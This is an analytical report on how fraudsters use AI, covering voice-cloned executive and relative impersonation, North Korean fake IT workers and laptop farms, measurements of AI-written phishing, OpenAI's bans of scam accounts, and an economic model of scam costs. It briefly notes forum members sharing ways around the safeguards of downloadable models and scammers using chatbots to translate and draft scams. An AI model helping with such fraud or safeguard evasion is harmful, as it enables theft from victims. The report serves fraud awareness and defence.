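People who impersonate American officials often want access rather than money. The FBI warned in May 2025 that people posing as senior officials were sending texts and AI-generated voice messages, many of them to current or former officials. After some friendly conversation, the sender would suggest moving to another messaging platform and send a link that could expose the target's accounts. In June someone posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress on the messaging app Signal, and left voicemails for at least two of them. American officials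 told reporters that the attempt was unsophisticated and had failed. In December the FBI renewed its warning and said the wider activity dated back to 2023.

Callers also use this kind of fraud against families by impersonating relatives. In July 2025 Sharon Brightwell, who lives near Tampa, Florida, answered a call from a sobbing woman who sounded exactly like her daughter and said she had injured a pregnant woman in a car crash. A man claiming to be the daughter's lawyer asked for $15,000 in cash as bail and told Brightwell not to explain the withdrawal to her bank. She gave the cash to a driver. The callers then demanded another $30,000, but before she could pay it, people close to her reached the real daughter, who was safe. The family believes that the callers cloned the voice from videos on social media, which is plausible but is the family's inference.

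### Attempts that failed

The attempted fraud at Ferrari in July 2024 resembles the Fideuram theft up to the phone call. An executive received WhatsApp messages from someone using an unfamiliar number and claiming to be Benedetto Vigna, the company's chief executive. The messages described a big acquisition that required discretion and a confidentiality agreement. In the call that followed, the caller spoke with Vigna's southern Italian accent and asked for help with a currency transaction. The executive noticed a slightly mechanical tone and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

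The fraudsters could prepare the accent, the photograph and the story, but the question worked because its answer came from a private conversation the same week and wasn't in any public recording or document.

In 2024, an employee at LastPass, which makes password-management software, received calls, texts and a voicemail in the chief executive's voice. The employee ignored them and told the security team because they were suspiciously urgent and came through WhatsApp, which the company did not normally use for business. The same year, staff at Wiz, a cloud-security company, got a voice message in which their chief executive, Assaf Rappaport, seemed to ask for login details. The message sounded wrong to them because they knew his everyday voice. Rappaport later said that the clone was made from a conference talk, and that he is nervous and sounds different on stage.

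The imitated voice gave the fraud away in only one of these three attempts, and that was because of the sample the fraudsters had used. The LastPass employee recognized the fraud without having to judge the voice.

### The common script

These frauds rely first on secrecy and then on urgency, as similar frauds did before the software existed. Secrecy keeps the target from asking a colleague who might know the request is false. A takeover is an ideal pretext because real takeovers are secret too, and a bank chairman would expect to sign a confidentiality agreement. A ransom demand or criminal charges against a relative also give the target a reason to keep quiet. Urgency leaves the target less time to think of checking.

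A second impostor makes the fraud more convincing. After one doubtful message, the target receives what feels like independent confirmation from a lawyer, a general or a screen full of colleagues, but it comes from the same people and adds no real evidence. Fideuram's fraudsters went further and contacted the chairman and the head of finance separately, so the two people who took part in the payments had each already heard the same false story. A rule that two people must approve a payment therefore protects a company only if at least one of them checks the request at its source.

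Most of the fraudsters also moved the conversation to a channel the organisation doesn't control, such as WhatsApp or Signal. Company filters don't examine messages there, and the fraudsters can explain an unfamiliar number by saying the deal is secret. This move is also one of the best clues for defenders, because at Fideuram, Ferrari and LastPass the channel or number was wrong from the start, before anybody had to judge a voice.

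Victims usually make several transfers; Fideuram made eleven, Arup fifteen and Moratti two. Each transfer shows the fraudsters whether the victim still believes the story, and they can continue until somebody objects. But splitting the money also gives banks more chances to notice the fraud. If Banco BPI's warning had reached Fideuram a day earlier, the last €42.565 million would probably not have been sent.

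### What the cases can prove

Even large losses become public slowly. Newspapers reported the two other Milan cases, one of them worth about €24 million, only after the Fideuram story, so the number of known cases depends partly on what journalists ask prosecutors about.

Failed attempts are even harder to count. LastPass and Wiz sell security, so they have a commercial reason to describe attacks they noticed. The failures that get reported also tend to involve an alert employee. Nobody reports it when a payment system refuses a new account or a clerk deletes the first email unread, although such events may stop far more fraud than clever questions do. These cases show that a question about a book can work, but not how often it works or whether it works better than a routine rule.

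The role of AI is the least certain part of most of these cases. The Arup claim comes from police, the New York claim from prosecutors who have yet to present their evidence, and the Fideuram claim from unnamed sources. In the Brightwell case, the family inferred it themselves. A trial in New York may not settle whether AI was used, because prosecutors could win convictions on all the charges (wire fraud, identity theft and money laundering) by proving that the men posed as executives, whatever tools they used.

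The silicone mask and the 2018 conviction show that the same stories worked without a clone. The strongest argument that cloning helps fraudsters is that it lets a stranger pose as someone whose voice the victim knows well, as at Fideuram or in the Brightwell call. A human mimic could imitate a famous minister, but rarely a lawyer or a daughter. So cloning probably lets fraudsters imitate a wider range of people, although no single case can prove it.

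### The cases against the FBI's total

The Fideuram theft, at $108 million, was more than three times the FBI's 2025 total of $30.3 million for AI-tagged business email compromise. The FBI's total doesn't include it, because the theft happened in 2026 and the Italian bank had no reason to report it to an American agency. The total also excludes the $25 million stolen from Arup in Hong Kong in 2024, a year before the FBI began counting mentions of AI.

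The New York indictment allows a fairer comparison, because most of the victims named in news reports are American and the alleged thefts span 2025. The FBI's $30.3 million, which counts losses from 2025 complaints that mentioned AI, could include less than a quarter of the alleged $129 million, even if it included no other gang's losses. The timing of the thefts or large foreign victims that the news reports don't name could explain the gap. It seems at least as likely that some American victims reported directly to investigators, or complained without knowing that the voice was synthetic. If the allegations are true, they are good evidence that the AI tag misses a lot of money.

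These cases are much weaker evidence that AI now drives this kind of fraud. Even if the whole $129 million had been lost in a single year, it would be only about 4% of the $3.05 billion that companies reported losing to business email compromise in 2025.

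## Cases of fake recruiters and fake job applicants

The people who deceived Fideuram's chairman had to sound like a lawyer he knew. Employment fraud is easier in that respect, because recruiters and applicants expect to deal with strangers and a fraudster can pose as any plausible person. Cloned voices therefore matter less in employment fraud than invented text, photographs and documents.

### How fake recruiters make money

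In the oldest method, the recruiter "hires" someone for a remote job and sends a forged cheque to cover a laptop and other equipment. The new employee deposits it and, once the money appears in the account, sends it to a supplier the recruiter recommended, who is really the fraudster. American banks usually have to release money from a deposited cheque within days, but can take weeks to discover a forgery. They then take the full amount back from the customer. In January 2017 the FBI warned college students about such offers, which advertised administrative work on university job boards. The FTC received more than 27,000 reports of fake cheques of all kinds in 2019, with a median loss of $1,988. A chatbot can now write a smoother job offer, but the fraud worked without one and still depends on the delay at the bank.

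In January 2025 Letitia James, New York's attorney general, sued to recover $2.2 million in cryptocurrency taken in a task scam. The unidentified scammers told victims to review products and to keep a balance at least as large as each product's price. The method James described doesn't require AI. In a clearer case of AI use, OpenAI found a task scam network, probably in Cambodia, using ChatGPT to translate its recruiting messages into languages including German and Swahili. Translation let the network approach more people, but its money still came from victims' deposits.

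Other fake recruiters want identity documents. *Smile, You’re on Camera*, a December 2025 report by Eldritch and García, describes one case. Several accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had offered dozens of developers about $3,000 a month to attend job interviews under someone else's name. García, a security researcher, replied while posing as one of those developers. The recruiter, who went by Aaron, asked for an identity document, a Social Security number, bank details, access to email and LinkedIn accounts, and round-the-clock control of a laptop. García would get 20% of the salary.

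There was no visible sign of AI use at this stage. The offer contained the line "Really appreacited at your good skills", which a chatbot is unlikely to have written. In October 2026, the FBI warned in *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* that North Korean workers also post such requests as freelance gigs on well-known job boards. The people who respond supply the names that fake applicants then use.

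Some fake employers also use job interviews to break into candidates' computers. They ask a programmer to complete a coding test, and the project that the candidate downloads and runs contains malicious software. In September 2026 the United States, Japan, Germany and Australia warned about a North Korean group that does this. The group has infected more than 30,000 devices worldwide, according to Starks (2026), in *International security agencies warn about North Korean hackers exploiting job seekers*. It takes personal data and cryptocurrency, and a candidate who does the test on a work laptop exposes their current employer too.

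AI has helped make the employers in these interviews look real. The security company Silent Push found AI-generated staff photographs in a network of fake cryptocurrency firms, according to CryptoSlate's *North Korean hackers used fake crypto firms to deliver malware*. In one case, the hackers seemed to have altered a real person's photograph with an AI image tool. The network also used stolen photographs, which would have worked nearly as well on their own.

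### How the North Korean scheme works

The best-documented fake applicants come from North Korea. UN sanctions oblige member states to send home most North Koreans who earn money on their territory, so the North Korean government places its IT workers in remote jobs under other people's names. The FBI estimates that the government receives 85–90% of what they earn. On 31 July, eleven governments warned in IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026) that the workers increasingly use AI to hide who they are. The workers no longer apply only for software jobs. The security company Huntress has seen applications in healthcare, sales and marketing, according to TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes*. In August, Alger (2026) reported in *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* that a US federal agency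 had hired one of the workers.

The worker first needs the name of someone who can legally work in the target country. A stolen or rented identity is better than an invented one because a background check then examines a real person's history. Aaron told García that a clean criminal record was "very critical". Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, stole American identities and sold them to North Korean workers, who used them to get jobs at 40 companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*.

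Fake applicants clearly use AI to prepare their applications. In July 2024 the security company KnowBe4 hired a software engineer whose application photo was a stock picture altered with AI. The applicant passed four video interviews because the person on screen matched the picture, and passed the background check because the identity belonged to a real American. KnowBe4 discovered the deception only when the new laptop began loading malicious software. Microsoft reported in *Jasper Sleet* (2025) that workers had used AI to put their own photographs into stolen identity documents and to make their CV pictures look more professional. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, found in April 2025 that the people running these schemes also used AI services to write CVs, test them against the kind of software recruiters use, and rehearse interviews.

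The worker may do the interview themselves, with software suggesting answers or translating, or may pay someone else to appear. The FBI says workers now pay Americans to join interviews and meetings on camera, take drug tests and give fingerprints.

The employer then ships a laptop to the address on the application, where a helper connects it to a home internet line and installs remote-control software. The worker operates it from a country such as China or Russia, while the employer's systems show a connection from an American home. Investigators call a home with several of these laptops a laptop farm. Christina Chapman ran one in Arizona, where agents seized more than 90 laptops in October 2023, each labelled with a company and a stolen identity, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025).

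Chatbots can help the worker keep the job. In its August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described North Korean operatives who used its model, Claude, to pass coding tests and then do the work at large American technology companies. Anthropic concluded that some of them could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. The eleven governments, by contrast, describe many of the workers as highly skilled. Both descriptions could be accurate, since there are thousands of workers and Anthropic sees only those who use its product. The FBI has also found workers who pay freelancers in Pakistan, India or Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do the whole job, which suggests they still find it worth paying people even with chatbots available.

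The wages go into an account the helper controls, and from there they go abroad. In October 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned two Russians, accusing each of laundering about $3.5 million in cryptocurrency for North Korean companies (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*).

According to the FBI, the workers "almost always" copy their employers' data, because most of them must record their screens as proof of their daily work. Some threaten to publish the data after a company dismisses them, and some have paid Americans to go to companies and intimidate the staff.

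### Sentences and sums

American prosecutors have mostly caught the helpers, who live where police can arrest them. The largest case after Chapman's concerned two New Jersey men, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, they and their partners used the identities of at least 80 Americans, set up shell companies to receive the wages, and kept hundreds of computers in several homes. A worker in their scheme also accessed a Californian defence contractor's files and took export-controlled data. Two smaller cases, Matthew Knoot's and Erick Prince's, ended in May 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*.

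| Helper | Prison sentence | Companies | Income from the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | 102 months (July 2025) | 311 | over $17m |
| Oleksandr Didenko | 60 months (February 2026) | 40 | not stated; forfeits over $1.4m |
| Kejia Wang | 108 months (April 2026) | over 100 | over $5m, shared with Zhenxing Wang |
| Zhenxing Wang | 92 months (April 2026) | same scheme | same scheme |
| Matthew Knoot | 18 months (May 2026) | at least 4 | over $250,000 |
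| Erick Prince | 18 months (May 2026) | over 64 | over $943,000 |

Chapman's scheme brought in about $55,000 per company and the Wangs' about $50,000. A full-time American programmer earns more than that in a year, and both schemes ran for years, so many of the placements were probably short. Employers' other costs can exceed the wages. The four companies in Knoot's case paid $250,000 in wages and then more than $500,000 to check and repair their systems.

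None of the official accounts of the Chapman, Wang, Knoot and Prince cases describes any use of AI in the fraud. That is weak evidence that no AI was used, because the charges, like those in the New York indictment, don't depend on it. But Prince's scheme began in June 2020 and the Wangs' in about 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a stolen identity and a laptop in an American home were enough to get people hired.

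The workers have since adapted to the prosecutions. In October 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against 14 people, alleging that a group had earned about $3 million from more than 70 employers, according to *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026). Agents had also searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized about 187 computers, or fewer than five per home, compared with more than 90 at Chapman's. This fits the FBI's observation that the workers now spread their laptops over many small farms. Prosecutors did not say whether the indictment and the Texas raids were linked, according to *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026).

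The convictions with a stated income and the October indictment together account for roughly $26 million over several years. The US Treasury estimates that the workers made nearly $800 million in 2024 alone, a figure that the law firm Baker McKenzie attributes to a Treasury announcement of March 2026. American officials have said that one worker can earn up to $300,000 a year. At that rate, about 2,700 workers would earn $800 million, and at ordinary salaries it would take more. The FBI says there are thousands of workers, so the estimate is possible, but there are far too few court cases to confirm it.

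### Two honeypots

Court documents contain little about how the workers spend their day. Two honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to watch fraudsters at work, give a better view. In the first, Eldritch and García accepted Aaron's offer and gave him access to García's "laptop". It was a virtual machine that recorded every click, run by ANY.RUN, a company that sells malware analysis.

Aaron checked the machine's hardware and apparent location, then signed in to his browser and accidentally copied his settings onto the machine. They included separate add-ons for filling in job applications, automating job searches, storing chatbot prompts, and suggesting answers to an interviewer's questions in real time. The researchers kept crashing the machine so that he couldn't harm anyone, and they held his attention for weeks. He never reached an interview on it, so the recordings show which AI tools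 he had but not how much they helped him.

*Smile, You're on Camera. Part 2* (Eldritch and García, August 2026) describes a more ambitious decoy, a fake cryptocurrency start-up. The researchers let a recruiter introduce a developer, "Angelo", who recommended "Jack", who in turn recommended "Lucas". They hired all three and gave them virtual desktops that recorded their activity.

The three men's identity documents involved a mix of AI and older methods. Angelo claimed to live in Texas but sent a Californian driving licence. Data stored in the image file showed that Google's Gemini model had processed it, and the picture carried the invisible watermark that Google puts in AI-made images. This licence was easier to catch than the one Lucas sent, which was a genuine photograph of somebody else's New York licence. The researchers think the photograph leaked after the licence's owner took it for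 an identity check.

Jack struggled with English and kept glancing away from the camera, apparently to read a live translation. When the translation seemed to fail during a team meeting, he had a coughing fit until the others excused him. The developers relied on ChatGPT for code and basic questions, and produced little that worked. This matches Anthropic's description of operatives who depend on a chatbot, but three workers are too few to represent thousands.

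Both investigations have limits. The researchers identified the men as North Korean from their contacts, tools and servers, and no court has tested that identification. ANY.RUN published both reports and uses them to advertise its product. The fake start-up barely checked its applicants, so they had little reason to use a more elaborate disguise. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Nisos investigated another group and found a similar mixture of AI in interviews and a laptop farm in the United States.

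### How often do applicants swap faces?

Claims of live face-swapping in interviews are much more common than documented cases. The FBI said in January 2025 that it had observed North Korean workers using the technique, and CrowdStrike, a security company, made a similar claim in its *2025 Threat Hunting Report*. Neither said how many interviews were involved. The eleven governments list video that looks manipulated among the warning signs for employers, but that doesn't show it happens often.

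Vidoc Security Lab, a Polish start-up, published a recording from early 2025 in which an applicant with an oddly smooth face refuses to hold a hand in front of it, a movement that often disrupts a face swap. Pindrop, which sells deepfake detection, described a candidate whose expressions didn't quite match the words, but outsiders have only the company's account of that interview. Neither company established who its applicant was. By contrast, neither honeypot report describes a face swap, although Aaron and the three developers all appeared on video. Microsoft wrote in June 2025 that it had not seen the workers combine AI voice and video.

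The count is surely too low, since a good face swap goes unnoticed and a company that hired an impostor has little reason to publish the interview. The software has also improved since 2025. But the workers have easier options. They can edit a still photograph to match their own face, as KnowBe4's applicant apparently did, and then appear on camera undisguised. Or they can pay an American to appear for them, which also gets them past fingerprint checks and drug tests. The growing use of paid stand-ins suggests that face-swapping is either too unreliable or gets workers past too few of the checks.

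Two recent findings could be signs of change. CrowdStrike reported that since May 2026 the workers have disguised video capture cards, which feed a video signal into a computer, as ordinary webcams. The cards could send face-swapped video, but they could also show unaltered video of a worker at another computer in another country. In November the FBI attributed thefts of more than $400 million in cryptocurrency to a North Korean group that used deepfake video calls, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026). That finding concerns theft rather than hiring, but if North Korean hackers can run such calls, the IT workers could probably learn to.

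AI helps with some steps of the scheme more than others. Without it, the workers would write worse applications, do badly in interviews in English and hold fewer jobs at once. They also need stolen or rented identities, so that the background check finds a real person, and helpers with an American address where the company can send the laptop. AI makes it easier to forge documents that can replace some of the identities, but a person still has to plug in the laptop.

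### Vendor counts and forecasts

CrowdStrike counted more than 320 cases of North Korean workers inside companies in the year to mid-2025, up 220% on the year before, which implies about 100 in the earlier year. The count covers cases that its own staff came across, so it could have risen because there were more workers, because CrowdStrike had more customers, or because customers looked harder after reading the FBI's warnings. Okta linked about 130 identities to more than 6,500 initial interviews at over 5,000 companies, or about 50 interviews for each identity. That is a useful measure of effort, but most of the interviews probably led to no job.

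The most widely repeated forecast comes from the research firm Gartner, which predicted in July 2025 that one in four candidate profiles worldwide would be fake by 2028. Gartner also reported a survey of 3,000 job candidates in which 6% admitted to interview fraud, either by posing as someone else or by having someone pose as them. The forecast can't be derived from this survey alone, because the survey doesn't measure growth and covers interview fraud rather than fake profiles. The 6% is also a poor measure of organised fraud, since it includes people who applied under their own names and had a friend sit the interview.

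## Traces of AI in real scam messages and accounts

Victims mention AI in their complaints only when they suspect scammers used it. Researchers can test scam messages for machine-written text whether or not the victim suspected AI, and AI companies can see what scammers type into their chatbots.

Few researchers have tested real scam messages for signs of AI. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 56 papers on phishing written by language models and listed only one as focusing on real-world phishing text. Most of the others cover phishing generated in a laboratory, tests of defences or how people react.

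### The AI-written share of malicious email

That paper comes from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda Networks, which sells email security. Its lead author was Wei Hao of Columbia. The team ran three programs that try to tell machine-written text from human writing on unsolicited and malicious emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

Nobody can be certain who wrote a real scam email, so researchers have to measure AI detectors' mistakes indirectly. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) assumes that people wrote the emails sent before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and counts it as a false positive when a detector flags one of them as machine-written. The team also tested the detectors on emails it had generated with language models, and took its headline estimates from the most precise detector,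 the one whose flags were most often right.

In April 2025, an estimated 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise emails were AI-generated. Some news reports have merged the two categories. Greenberg, in *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated*, gives 51% as the share of all malicious and spam emails, but it applies only to spam, which includes unwanted advertising as well as fraud.

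Barracuda's account doesn't give the detector's false-positive rate, which affects the 14% figure more than the 51%. Suppose a detector flags a share F of all emails, including a share a of the human-written ones and b of the machine-written ones. The true AI share is then (F − a) / (b − a). If the detector wrongly flagged 2% of human emails and missed nothing, the 51% would fall to 50% and the 14% to about 12%. If it never flagged a human email but missed a fifth of the machine-written ones, the true shares would be about 64% and 17.5%. In both cases, the AI share would still be much higher for spam.

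The detector may well flag messages that a person devised and a chatbot only translated or corrected. The scam-compound workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed mainly used chatbots in this way, so the 51% is better read as the share of spam written with some help from AI than as the share AI composed. The false-positive rate comes from mail written in 2022 and may have changed now that people have spent years reading chatbot prose. The sample also contains only mail that Barracuda caught. If AI helps emails get past filters, AI text would be more common in the mail that got through than in the sample.

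AI use has also grown outside fraud. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that just under a quarter of crawlable web pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, after growth of 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. At that rate, the share was about 13% in April 2025, close to the 14% for business email compromise in the same month. The comparison is rough, because the detectors differed and the web still includes many pages from before ChatGPT. But it suggests that business email fraudsters used AI about as much as people who write websites, while spammers used it much more than either group. The web share has nearly doubled since then, so the email estimates are probably too low for late 2026.

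Security vendors give higher figures. BetaNews' *40 percent of BEC attacks are AI generated* reports that VIPRE Security Group, which sells email protection, found that 40% of business email compromise messages were AI-generated. But VIPRE classed 49% of all the spam it detected as business email compromise, so its definition is probably much broader than the one in Hao's study and includes a lot of ordinary spam. Chen and colleagues repeat an industry figure that 82.6% of phishing emails show "signs of AI use", close to the KnowBe4 adviser's claim of more than 80%. Showing signs of AI use is a looser test than being AI-generated, and false positives could inflate the figure further. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, the uncorrected detector found substantially more AI text than the corrected estimate, even on pages that predate commercial language models.

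### Better wording, familiar tactics

The emails that the detector attributed to AI were more formal, more sophisticated in their language and had fewer grammatical mistakes than the others. Some of this is circular, since a detector that has learned what chatbot prose looks like will pick out formal, correct writing. The emails attributed to AI did not differ significantly from the others in how urgently they pressed the recipient to act, which is a more informative finding. Hao told Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, that attackers were mainly using AI to improve the quality of their emails and had not changed their strategies.

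The team also found spam emails that looked like rewordings of one message. Barracuda thinks attackers are testing which wording gets past filters and attracts the most clicks, as advertisers do, and Wang lists this among the study's findings. But the emails only show that several versions exist. Spammers would have reason to vary the wording even without comparing the results, because a filter that has learned to block one version may let another through.

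A larger and more recent collection shows a change in tactics that owes little to better writing. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, analysed 2.9 million distinct phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026. They did not estimate how many were written by AI, but they found that 73% asked the recipient to follow a link. Fake invoices are the exception. The share asking the recipient to make contact offline, usually by phone, rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. A fraudster doesn't need a language model to put a phone number on a fake invoice. Once the victim calls, the persuasion happens in a conversation, and email detectors will not find any AI used there.

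### Accounts that OpenAI has closed

OpenAI's reports describe what scammers typed into ChatGPT before the company banned them, and task scams come up repeatedly. OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025) describes accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that translated short comments between Urdu and English for a fake-review scheme. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025), the network that recruited in German and Swahili also wrote in Spanish, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. It offered high pay for liking social media posts and encouraged recipients to recruit others. The scam was old, but a gang in Cambodia would once have struggled to find staff who could write Kinyarwanda.

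OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used the company's model for scripts, impersonation, translation and keeping victims engaged. Bîzgă (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks*, describes a case from the summer of 2026 involving a criminal network in Southeast Asia that ran romance, investment and gambling scams and posed as law enforcement. The network used ChatGPT for fake personas, translation and promotional material, and also for its internal operations.

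The same network generated pictures advertising jobs in Cambodia, which OpenAI published in redacted form. The adverts were for staff, but the people who answered them may have become victims too. Some of the conversations mentioned apparent detention, escape attempts and the legal position of people trafficked and forced to work in scams, though OpenAI says the conversations can't establish what happened to any particular person.

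Almost all of this is office work that scammers already did without AI. The case closest to a new method is a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia, which OpenAI described in February 2026. Its staff prompted ChatGPT by hand for some of the work and used an automated chatbot for the rest, a combination that OpenAI called unusual. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and doesn't present them as a sample, so they can't show what share of scammers' accounts are used for something new.

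OpenAI also says that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. This ratio is a poor guide to harm because it counts uses, and one translated script can go to thousands of people, while a customer who pastes in a suspicious text protects only one. OpenAI can also count only the scam use it recognises, and a fraudster translating a polite email looks like any other user.

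No single AI company sees a whole scam operation. OpenAI noted in February 2026 that groups may use different AI models at different points in their work. A scammer who runs a downloaded model on their own computer doesn't appear in any AI company's records.

### What fraudsters say on criminal forums

People on criminal forums discuss tools that AI companies never see. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used an archive of more than 100 million posts kept by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. They collected 97,895 threads related to AI from November 2022 to December 2025 and read 3,203 of them closely, then extended the data to July 2026. AI-assisted coding seemed to dominate when they had a language model pick out relevant threads, but random samples showed that other uses were far more common. Published case studies may mislead in the same way, because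 people select them for being interesting.

Hughes and colleagues found that forum members used AI most in schemes that earn very little per attempt and already depended on automation, such as some romance scams and mass-produced websites that collect advertising money. Talk of deepfakes in company fraud was mostly speculation or discussion of news reports. Members often discussed voice cloning but disagreed about how well it worked. One seller of sexual content under a fake persona claimed to answer messages with a cloned voice, which made customers more trusting, and to use live deepfake video "in very specific cases", but nobody has checked that account. Another member said that victims could easily expose an unsupervised chatbot by asking a complicated question.

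AI also made some fraudsters' business harder. Romance scammers complained that potential victims had become more suspicious and that some now preferred a chatbot as a companion. A few scammers responded by offering more personal attention at a higher price. In 2026, AI became routine on the forums. Members asked for services such as removing watermarks from AI-made images, and more of them cheated one another by selling fake access to Claude, Anthropic's model.

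This patchy use seems to conflict with Gressel and colleagues' interviews, in which chatbots were part of daily work in the scam compounds. The findings probably differ because they cover different groups. Anyone can join these forums, and many members are hobbyists or small traders, while a compound employs hundreds of people who write to strangers all day in languages they may not know well. Hughes and colleagues themselves suspect that AI-assisted company fraud is the work of more professional groups, which wouldn't appear on an open forum.

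They also argue that if AI were producing large gains, somebody would be selling tools or guides for it on the forums, as happened with earlier methods. That is good evidence about tools amateurs could buy, but weaker evidence about organised groups, which have little reason to sell a method that works.

Forum members shared ways to get around the safeguards on downloadable models, whose use AI companies can't observe. But these models were generally much worse than the commercial ones, slower, and demanding on hardware. Most of the adoption that Hughes and colleagues saw was of mainstream products, so the companies can probably observe a good part of amateur use. Better downloadable models would reduce that share.

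### Synthetic voices in scam calls

Measuring how many scam calls use AI voices requires many recordings of real calls. Researchers already collect these with honeypots, which are phone lines set up only to answer unknown callers. *Robocalls* (2026), a paper on international spam calls, describes a project that received 1,481,201 unsolicited calls in 11 months on up to 66,606 lines, and a 2025 continuation that analysed about 3 million. Testing such recordings for synthetic speech could show how widely mass callers use it, although a synthetic voice is not necessarily a clone of a real person's. The recordings would be much less useful for studying calls like the one Sharon Brightwell received, because a fraudster who has cloned a daughter's voice calls her mother, not a random number.

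### How this fits with the complaints

The sharpest conflict with the FBI's figures is over business email compromise. If AI-written messages had led to complaints as often as other messages did, about 3,500 of the 24,768 complaints in 2025 (14%) would have involved them. Victims mentioned AI in 135. Barracuda's 14% covers only emails it detected, while many complaints involve hacked mailboxes or phone calls, but that alone cannot explain so large a gap. The gap fits the idea that victims rarely notice AI that only corrects or translates text, and it suggests that the FBI's tag misses most uses of AI in this kind of fraud.

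The evidence on losses is more consistent. AI's share of business email compromise rose from almost nothing in late 2022 to 14% in April 2025, while reported losses barely grew between 2023 and 2025. Improving the wording of scams without changing the tactics could easily have such a small effect.

In the complaint data, most of the growth in job scams comes from deposits and cryptocurrency, and the task scams in OpenAI's reports made their money from the same kind of deposits. AI's clearest contribution to those scams was translation. American complaint statistics are a poor place to look for that contribution, because someone in Rwanda who is scammed in Kinyarwanda is unlikely to file a complaint with the FBI.

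## How language models change the cost of a scam

Scammers mostly use chatbots to translate, polish and draft messages, so AI has probably helped them so far mainly by making conversations with targets cheaper. The value of that saving depends on what those conversations cost before. Herley's 2012 paper, *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, explains why that cost shapes a scam.

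Herley studied emails that offer a share of a stolen West African fortune in return for money up front. On a website that catalogues scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named a different West African country. Scammers invent these stories, so they could just as easily claim to be writing from Switzerland, and many people already associate Nigeria with this scam.

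Herley argues that an absurd scam email saves labour. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but someone has to write the long correspondence that follows each reply. Scammers waste the most labour on people who reply, ask questions for a week and then back out. An absurd email puts most of these people off at the start. A more plausible one would bring more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but he argues that it would earn less overall.

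The argument fits in one line:

profit = (people who pay × gain from each) − (everyone who replies × cost of handling a reply)

Herley's equation includes a separate handling cost only for people who never pay, because the gain from those who do is calculated after subtracting the cost of dealing with them.

Herley's paper contains no data on scammers' costs or earnings, and not everyone accepts its account of the victims. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a flyingpenguin blog post replying to Herley, cites a linguist, Ottenheimer, who said the victims were mostly well-educated people such as professors, doctors and lawyers. That is a fair objection to the idea that the emails pick out naive people, but the cost argument still works as long as people who answer an absurd email are more likely to pay than people who would answer only a sensible one.

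### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a scammer contacts 100,000 people, of whom 100 are susceptible. Fifty of those reply, and 10 of them pay $2,000 each, for a total of $20,000. Another 1,998 people reply but never pay, so the scammer has 2,048 conversations to handle.

If each conversation costs $30 in labour, the scam loses $41,440. If software handles each one for $0.50, the scam makes a profit of $18,976. If the public then becomes warier and only half as many susceptible people reply and pay, the profit is still about $8,990.

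Now suppose the scammer sends a clumsy message instead. Only 25 susceptible people reply, 8 of them pay, and just 100 others write back.

| Cost of handling a reply | Profit from the plausible message | Profit from the clumsy message |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | −$41,440 | $12,250 |
| $0.50 | $18,976 | $15,938 |

With these numbers, a clumsy message is more profitable than a plausible one when a reply costs more than about $2. Below that, the scammer does better to sound plausible and talk to everyone who answers. If Herley is right about why scam emails were absurd, scammers no longer have that reason to write them that way once conversation is cheap.

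Cheaper conversations also make smaller thefts profitable. The plausible message leads to about 205 conversations for each person who pays. To break even, the scammer has to take more than $6,000 from each payer at $30 a conversation, but only about $102 at $0.50.

Lower costs also make it worthwhile to approach populations with few likely victims. Herley calls the share of people who would pay d, the net gain from each of them G, and the cost of pursuing one person C. Pursuing everybody is profitable only if d is greater than C / (G + C). If 1% of people would pay, the gain has to be more than 99 times the cost. Otherwise, the scammer has to guess who will pay, and be more selective as payers get rarer. In one of Herley's calculations, the gain is nine times the cost. When the share who would pay falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, the most profitable strategy goes from pursuing 82% of those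 who would pay to pursuing 34%, so the number of victims falls about 24-fold. But the best strategy depends on (1 − d)/d × C/G, so if the cost also fell tenfold, the scammer could go back to pursuing about 82%.

Languages fit the same logic, since a gang no longer has to find and pay people who speak each one.

### Published costs

Researchers have published costs that can replace the assumed $30 and $0.50, although each covers a different part of the work.

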